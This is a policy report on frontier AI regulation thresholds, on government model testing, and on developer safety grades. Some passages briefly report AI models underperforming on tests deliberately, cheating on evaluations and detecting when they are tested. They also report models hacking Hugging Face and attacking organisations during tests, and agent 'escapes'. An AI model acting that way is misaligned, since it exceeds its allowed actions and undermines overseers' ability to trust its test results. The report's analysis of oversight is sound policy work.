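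The law also requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology is carrying out the review and took public comments until June 2026. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can check who meets them. Outsiders have difficulty checking who meets a compute threshold because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have to estimate it.

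The review is unlikely to extend the law to companies like firm C. Its stated purpose is to keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass.

The European Commission has more freedom. It can change both the 10^25 threshold and the criteria for designating individual models by delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

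Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The official would have to set each threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, which could be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that.

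## Do compute and revenue thresholds measure danger?

Nobody has found that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. California first tried the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often rely on proxies like this, but a proxy for danger can miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones, and compute and revenue thresholds do so for different reasons.

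### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links training compute to risk through a model's abilities. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error on the material it learns to predict. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and a more able model can do more harm if misused and attracts more users who depend on it. Researchers have measured the link between compute and loss many times and call the regularities scaling laws. The other links are looser, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

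They still favour compute thresholds, largely for practical reasons. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts, when a regulator can still ask them to protect the weights against theft. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's data or code. Cheating is also hard, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

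Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

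Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter. A developer that crossed it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the precautions it had to take would depend on the results. The EU already regulates online platforms this way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, likewise calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It says officials should be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

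### Ability that the count leaves out

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and they did not expect later improvements to let a model skip several generations. A few months later OpenAI released o1, which had learned through trial and error to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. By 2025, industry observers estimated that 10–20% of training compute was spent after pre-training.

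California and the EU count the operations used in fine-tuning toward their thresholds, but this solves only part of the problem, because an operation used for the newer methods can add far more ability than one used for pre-training. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, the leading model on its release, was trained with about two-thirds of the operations in California's threshold.

A model can also gain ability when it runs, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the revoked US executive order accounts for the compute this uses. Ansari suggests that a system trained with 10^24 operations could use such compute to match one trained with 10^26, though this is an illustration and not a measurement.

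Adding all run-time compute to the count would not help. A popular chatbot uses enormous amounts of compute to answer easy questions, which does not make it more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a count would include so many models that it could no longer separate the strong from the weak. Compute per task would be a better measure, but whoever runs the model chooses how much to use, often long after the developer has reported its training total.

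In distillation, a model learns from another model's outputs, and the compute used to train that other model is counted only in the other model's total. DeepSeek reported that developing its V3 model cost less than $6 million. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this figure leaves out the training of R1, a stronger model from which V3 learned. The example is imperfect because Epoch AI records R1 as a further-trained version of V3, so V3 presumably learned from an earlier version of R1. The general complaint is still fair, because a narrow count rewards developers for moving compute into activities that the rules don't cover.

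Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned experiments, and require it to file an itemised report that auditors can check. They would also set separate thresholds for money and compute, because text written by people costs a lot but uses no compute, while model-generated text is cheap but uses plenty. These rules would still not fully cover distillation between companies, because a firm that bought answers from a rival's model would have to count their price and the compute used to generate them, but not the compute that trained the model.

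### Dangerous models far below the line

Compute is a useful guide to danger only where scaling laws hold, and Heim and Koessler doubt that they hold for specialised biological tools. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many laboratories. Epoch AI searched for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none.

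*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. This is better evidence against controls on chip exports than against SB 53, since no Californian law would supervise a foreign army. But it shows that a system built for one task can be lethal with very little compute.

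*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility of several triggers, one based on general ability and others on particular dangers. A trigger for biological dangers would need a measure other than compute, and there is no agreed alternative.

### Figures that nobody checks

Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders could verify compute, but Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), finds that the EU and the revoked US order both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Companies do not always track the exact compute they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so some developers may not know the correct figure. Honest companies could also disagree about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count the same stretch of training twice if the run fails and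 restarts from an earlier point.

Outside estimates are too rough to settle borderline cases. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 operations and rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. When a language model's developer discloses little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5. If that estimate is off by the average factor, the true figure is about 2.9 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^26, on either side of California's threshold of 10^26.

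Cloud companies could do better, because their billing records already list the chips and hours each customer uses. Ansari considers such monitoring possible today, but one provider's records do not cover chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere. Checks would therefore work best on a start-up that rents all its chips from one provider and worst on Google and Meta, which train on their own hardware.

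### A fixed line in a growing field

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name four models trained with at least 10^25 operations. About a year later, Epoch AI counted 33 and could not rule out another 22. Some of the 33 already existed in July 2024, so the actual growth was smaller than these counts suggest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

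Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar projection for 10^26. It estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumes other models will be spread out in size below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. It counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record, and does not count fine-tuned versions separately.

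| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26, start of 2027 | Models above 10^26, start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario also had about ten models above the line by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's published estimates put far fewer above it. xAI's Grok-3 was the first, in February 2025, followed by Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. The projection could still be right, because the leading developers now reveal less about training and several of their models have no estimate.

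On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 and would have reached almost 7 × 10^27 by then. Sacks was arguing that a 10^25 threshold is far below the frontier, so he had no reason to understate the figure. If he is about right, the number of models above 10^26 is probably in the lower part of Epoch AI's range, though it would still be growing.

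As chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold reaches companies with less and less money, which Heim and Koessler accept as a reason to raise it. But training methods also improve, which is a reason to lower it. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year, so what took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after somewhere between 17 months and four years. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, one of the options Heim and Koessler describe, would keep the number of covered models manageable but let increasingly capable models go unexamined. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, is already below every general threshold in force.

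Sacks was complaining about a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. In October he wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But the framework behind the draft would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly income from AI passed $500 million or its yearly AI research budget passed $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the draft keeps that condition, cheaper compute alone would not bring a start-up under the bill.

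### Revenue

Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many people use a company's products and how easily it can pay for lawyers and auditors, but not to what its models can do. A company still developing its first model has no revenue from it. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn little from the model even if thousands of people run it.

The blog post *More on SB 53*, written before the law passed, argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer if a lean start-up made it, so a law concerned with dangerous abilities has no reason to go easier on companies with low sales. The writer, who thinks the risks are small and the law not worth its cost for any company, is criticizing the bill as inconsistent, and that criticism is correct.

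The same post defends the exemption on the grounds that a safety programme is expensive. If every developer had to run one, established companies would barely notice the cost, but some newcomers might never attempt a large model. Defenders can add that almost no company with low revenue trains at this scale, so the exemption covers very few developers.

Epoch AI's list of 33 models from twelve developers allows a rough check of that claim. The five frontier labs made 23 of the models, and four other very large companies (Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia) made one each. The remaining six came from Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai. The largest is Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, at an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Even if the true figure were 2.2 times the estimate, it would be below 10^26.

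xAI, which was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, comes closest to being an exception. But SB 53 counts the revenue of companies under the same owner, and Elon Musk's other businesses would probably have taken xAI over $500 million. So apparently no developer that had crossed California's compute threshold by mid-2025 would have escaped the heavier duties through low revenue.

The answer may be different now, because some companies without sales have enough money to cross the compute threshold. Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025, which would pay for the chips in a 10^26-operation training run many times over at Heim and Koessler's prices.

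The small number also weakens the defence. If the exemption benefits only one or two companies, removing it would burden only those companies, and a firm that can spend $70 million on a single training run can probably afford to write a safety plan. The case for lighter duties is stronger for smaller firms, such as Mistral, that a 10^25 threshold would reach.

Revenue is also a flawed measure for large companies, since many earn it outside AI. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks and hospital groups. Nearly all of them will license a model instead of training one, so they will have no duties under SB 53. The law gives the rare retailer or bank that considers building its own model a small extra reason not to.

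### Regulating the company by what it spends

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on the company rather than the model. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer both the amount and the use of spending as the measure only as illustrations, and would also consider counting only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

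They base their approach on bank regulation. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it once. A bank's product, however, can suddenly become dangerous because of a failure elsewhere in the bank. They think an AI developer is more like the bank. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's models. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together, none of which crosses a compute threshold by itself. Rules that apply only to individual models would not cover these risks.

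Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. The company would regularly report on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, and report major decisions in between.

A spending trigger has a clear advantage over a revenue trigger because it would cover a start-up with large investors and no customers, even before its first release. It would also need updating less often than a compute threshold. A company could try to divide its research among subsidiaries, but bank regulators already have rules for treating companies under common control as one. It would be harder to decide what counts as AI research at a company such as Amazon or Meta, which also uses AI to sort products and posts.

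A threshold based on research and development spending can miss companies behind the frontier. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in cyber ability in October 2026, had spent less than half the sample threshold on research and development the year before. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to many such companies, their approach would still be needed but might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for what it would miss. This is a serious concession, because on the lags measured so far, that spread takes months.

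### Triggers based on tested ability

A system's abilities are a better measure of danger than its developer's revenue or the compute used to train it. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The leading followers are four to ten months behind, so this definition would cover Moonshot and Z.ai however little compute they used. Gupta and Reddie go further and would judge systems by whether they can cause harm, using continually updated tests that also cover narrow systems.

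The table compares the four kinds of trigger. The start-up, the protein-design firm and the retailer are invented, and the start-up is assumed to spend $1.5 billion a year on research.

| Developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Within a year of the best on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for its largest models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
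| Start-up with a 2 × 10^26 model and no sales | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, once someone tests it |
| Z.ai | Not on estimates up to mid-2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Firm with a narrow protein-design model | No | No | No | Only if the tests include biology |
| Retailer that lightly adapts a strong open model | No | Yes | No | Yes, once someone tests it |

Tests of a model's abilities measure danger best, but they are much harder to use in law. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and that a low score does not prove an ability is absent. A developer can choose favourable tests or train a model to score badly, and a model might underperform deliberately. Results also arrive only during or after training, too late for precautions that should begin before training.

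Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, companies would have a reason not to look for one. The public relies heavily on developers' own research into these dangers, so a badly designed trigger could leave everyone knowing less. Requiring companies to run fixed tests would reduce this temptation, but the law would have to impose that requirement on a company before anyone knew how capable its model was.

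Public leaderboards could help regulators find general models that may be dangerous. Epoch AI found lesser-known developers for its list by looking for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have used more than 10^25 operations. A regulator could do the same and order fuller tests of the models it found. This method would miss models that a company used only internally and biological tools that never appear on general leaderboards. It might also fail to identify a model's developer, as the case of Z.ai's anonymous Ox Alpha showed.

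Heim and Koessler propose combining the measures, using compute to determine which companies must test their models and the test results to determine what else those companies must do. That works for companies above the compute threshold. A model below it would get a serious test only if its developer volunteered or an outsider had already taken an interest in it.

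## Which developers do testers, regulators and courts watch?

Governments already test many models that no law requires developers to submit. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of this testing. They need the developer's consent to test a model before its release, and nearly all the developers that have agreed are large and well known.

### Testing before release

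CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that CAISI can measure a model's capabilities, including those that safeguards would block. The developers decide for themselves whether to act on the results.

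Model capability does not fully explain which developers are on this list. Microsoft is on it, although Sexton counted no Microsoft model among that month's seven frontier models. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek all had models among the seven, but none of these three developers appears in CAISI's announcements.

In Britain, AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also works with one specialist, the voice company ElevenLabs, to study the security and social effects of artificial voices. AISI researches biological tools too, and in October 2026 it reported that leaving dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models works well as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning may undo it.

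AISI can lose access to new models at short notice. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to AISI, although similar American organisations had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. It dropped the request in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). By then AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

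The United States has also set up a wider voluntary scheme. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Classified tests are used to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the tests measure ability, a start-up's model could in principle qualify as easily as OpenAI's. But the start-up would have to volunteer, and outsiders cannot check which models qualify. The White House finished the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to discuss the scheme and said it was consulting a broader group, according to The Indian Express'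 *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to join White House AI security meeting*.

### Testing followers after release

Testers also evaluate follower developers' models, but later. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Among followers, testers do select by ability. For its own comparison, AISI chose the open-weight models most likely to lead in cyber ability when they came out.

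Open weights make this work easier in some ways. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, so it needed no permission from Z.ai and faced no usage cap. Open-weight models can also cost less to test. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But CAISI published its assessment 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, when nobody could recall them.

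The two institutes moved faster with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April.

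The second test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. These results are preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from this second test alone. Moonshot also had very little time to change anything, with only four days left before the planned release of the weights.

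### What limits the testers

Testers of closed models work on terms that the developers set. In July 2026, some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, which rules out large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to the work being voluntary, because testers have to stay on the developers' "good side". Chan adds that models increasingly cheat on tests and detect when they are being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

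Tests that can still distinguish between strong models are expensive. One client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a benchmark of serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those prices, CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would buy 100 to 200 flaws.

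That budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in early November it had no permanent director. Two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. Its reports were one of the main public sources on Chinese followers, so outsiders now know less about models such as GLM-5.3. No title in AISI's list of updates up to late October mentions GLM-5.3.

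### Investigations and lawsuits

Official action in 2026 focused mostly on two companies. On 12 June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that barred foreigners from using them, and Anthropic cut off all customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ten days later OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly more than Mythos 5. Neither OpenAI nor the White House would tell Axios why OpenAI could release the model, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can now download, later scored between those two models on CyberGym.

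The government may have had a technical reason for treating the three models differently, since one benchmark can't prove that they were equally dangerous. But politics may also have played a part. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The difference in treatment did not last long. OpenAI soon limited the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the controls on Anthropic were temporary.

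In October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to send demands to other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

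The European Commission has so far only asked the same two companies for information. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The AI Act exempts research, so the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal testing.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices. The defendants are the five frontier labs or their owners.

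An earlier FTC inquiry included a much smaller company, Character Technologies. In September 2025 the agency ordered it, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Its models were not at the frontier, but it had many young users, and bereaved parents had sued it.

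Western officials have also investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese follower. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot and opened an investigation, and the Texas attorney general opened another in February.

The 2026 investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI followed the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI revealed in July that its models had hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations. A developer that had a similar accident and kept quiet would probably not be under investigation. In October Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents. If the task force enforces this rule, developers could gain less by keeping quiet.

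### Twelve developers compared

The table shows signs of ability alongside the attention described above. A dash means that no test, agreement or case in this report covers the developer. The third column names an organisation that has scored the developer's models for ability, not safety.

| Developer | Sign of ability | Independent index | Government testing | Investigations and suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
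| Anthropic | ECI 174 (November 2026) | Epoch AI | Before release, US and UK | FTC 2026, European Commission, nonprofits |
| OpenAI | Roughly level with Anthropic on ECI (November 2026) | Epoch AI | Before release, US and UK | FTC 2025 and 2026, European Commission, eight states, nonprofits |
| Google DeepMind | On Sexton's frontier list (May 2026) | Artificial Analysis | Before release, US and UK | FTC 2025, nonprofits |
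| Meta | On Sexton's frontier list (May 2026) | Epoch AI | — | FTC 2025, nonprofits |
| SpaceXAI | On Sexton's frontier list (May 2026) | Epoch AI | Agreement with US | FTC 2025, nonprofits |
| Moonshot | ECI 152, when the leader had 159 (May 2026) | Epoch AI | After release, US and UK | — |
| Alibaba | ECI just above 150 (April 2026) | Epoch AI | — | — |
| Z.ai | ECI about 150 (April 2026) | Epoch AI | After release, US and UK | — |
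| DeepSeek | About eight months behind US leaders (April 2026) | Epoch AI | After release, US and UK | Italy and Texas 2025 |
| Amazon | 177 days behind earlier leaders (December 2026) | Artificial Analysis | — | — |
| Reflection | Passed 1% of research tasks, against 68% for GPT-6 Astra | — | — | — |
| Character Technologies | No score, companion chatbots | — | — | FTC 2025 |

Independent graders cover at least ten of the twelve companies, governments test or have agreed to test seven, and seven have an entry in the last column. The five frontier labs are both famous and capable, so their rows cannot show whether fame or capability draws attention. Companies that rank higher on one than the other are more informative. Amazon is a household name with a weaker model, and the table lists no government test or case involving it, so fame alone is not enough. Both governments have tested models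 from Moonshot, which few people outside the industry had heard of before 2026. Character Technologies drew the FTC's attention because of who used its product.

Nationality may also matter. DeepSeek is the only one of the four Chinese companies with an entry in the last column, though the table excludes actions by Chinese regulators. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score on the same day, but only Moonshot appears in the testing column, possibly because Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its strongest models private, so testers can't download them.

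Twelve hand-picked companies can provide counterexamples to a simple rule such as "regulators only chase famous names", but they cannot show how strongly attention tracks ability, because choosing different follower companies would change every count. The measures of ability also come from different months and tests.

### Where ability and attention come apart

The mismatch is clearest for developers a few months behind the leaders. Kimi K3 has once completed a simulated attack that no model could complete before April, and anyone with enough hardware can run it without supervision. Testers had one week with it. A closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic with the same ability could have been tested before release, and its developer could still have changed it afterwards.

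Well-funded laboratories that have released little are harder to judge. Reflection had the money for a very large training run in 2025, but outsiders could not evaluate its model, Beam, until 2026. Beam's low scores suggest that outsiders missed little by waiting. Another laboratory with the same money could build a stronger model and keep it private. It would have no users to complain and no public scores, and outsiders could test the model only if the laboratory volunteered it. A private model is less open to misuse than a published one, so the main dangers would be theft and accidents inside the company.

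The strongest models may be inside the most famous companies, where even good testers see them late. Based on the delays Cloutier and colleagues give, a 30-day review would have covered about a seventh of the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and about a quarter of the time between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. Chatham House objects that checks just before release do nothing to slow or control development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants testing during training because a badly behaved model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test, is good evidence for his view.

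### Whether the attention is well placed

Those who defend the current pattern can reply that the most watched companies are also the most capable, and the evidence on cyber ability supports them. In December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. AISI has yet to publish results on that network for other laboratories, but it expects to test their frontier models. A small testing centre should examine the most capable models first, and its findings give people who protect networks several months' warning before less advanced developers catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI also had real accidents, so regulators did not choose them for their fame alone.

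The argument is weaker for safeguards, because each developer builds its own and testing OpenAI's does not show how well Z.ai's work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested.

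## Do less closely watched developers take fewer precautions?

Government testers measure models but rarely publish anything about a developer's internal rules, its safety staff or what it would do if a test went badly. Several outside groups have tried to grade developers on these precautions, and the frontier labs mostly score higher than the followers. But there are exceptions in both directions, and many of the grades depend on what a company chooses to disclose.

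### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, mainly AI, chose the companies from Arena, a public ranking of models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered continued investment and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The nine do not include Moonshot, Amazon or any specialist developer. Readers can therefore use the results to compare frontier labs with some well-known followers, but not to learn about obscure firms.

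Seven academics and governance experts, selected by the institute, did the grading. They read evidence collected up to 3 June and gave each company a grade from A to F in up to six domains:

- Risk assessment covers the tests a company ran on its current models.
- Current harms covers scores on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks covers published plans for severe risks.
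- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying on safety laws.

Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the domains.

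Most of the evidence is public, and the companies wrote much of it. The institute also sent each company 35 questions and counted answering them as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. It admits it cannot independently check companies' claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It could not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

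### What the grades show

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
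| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, although one sentence in the full document lists the grade as a C+. The C fits the grading scale, because OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

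A rough test of whether bigger labs are more careful is to compare the five frontier labs' grades with the compute they used at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Rank by compute | Rank by grade | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is then:

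1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.7

Five labs can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those would give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so a match this good would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The compute ranking is also uncertain. If DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI, the correlation falls to 0.6.

Size alone explains the other companies' scores poorly. Alibaba scored almost exactly the same as the far smaller Z.ai, and xAI, a frontier lab, scored below both. In the domain of current harms, which depends least on a company's own documents, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. Reviewers marked Meta and xAI down partly for harm to children.

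### Who publishes safety plans

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more have joined them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. They are the five frontier labs, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Six months later, the followers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute. Of the nine companies in its Index, only the five frontier labs have a framework.

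The pattern is less clear outside the Index. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is much less famous than Amazon or xAI, but its framework, unlike theirs, sets conditions under which it would stop developing a model. Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, does not define the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and neither do Cohere and Naver. All twelve companies published their frameworks before California began requiring developers to do so in January 2026.

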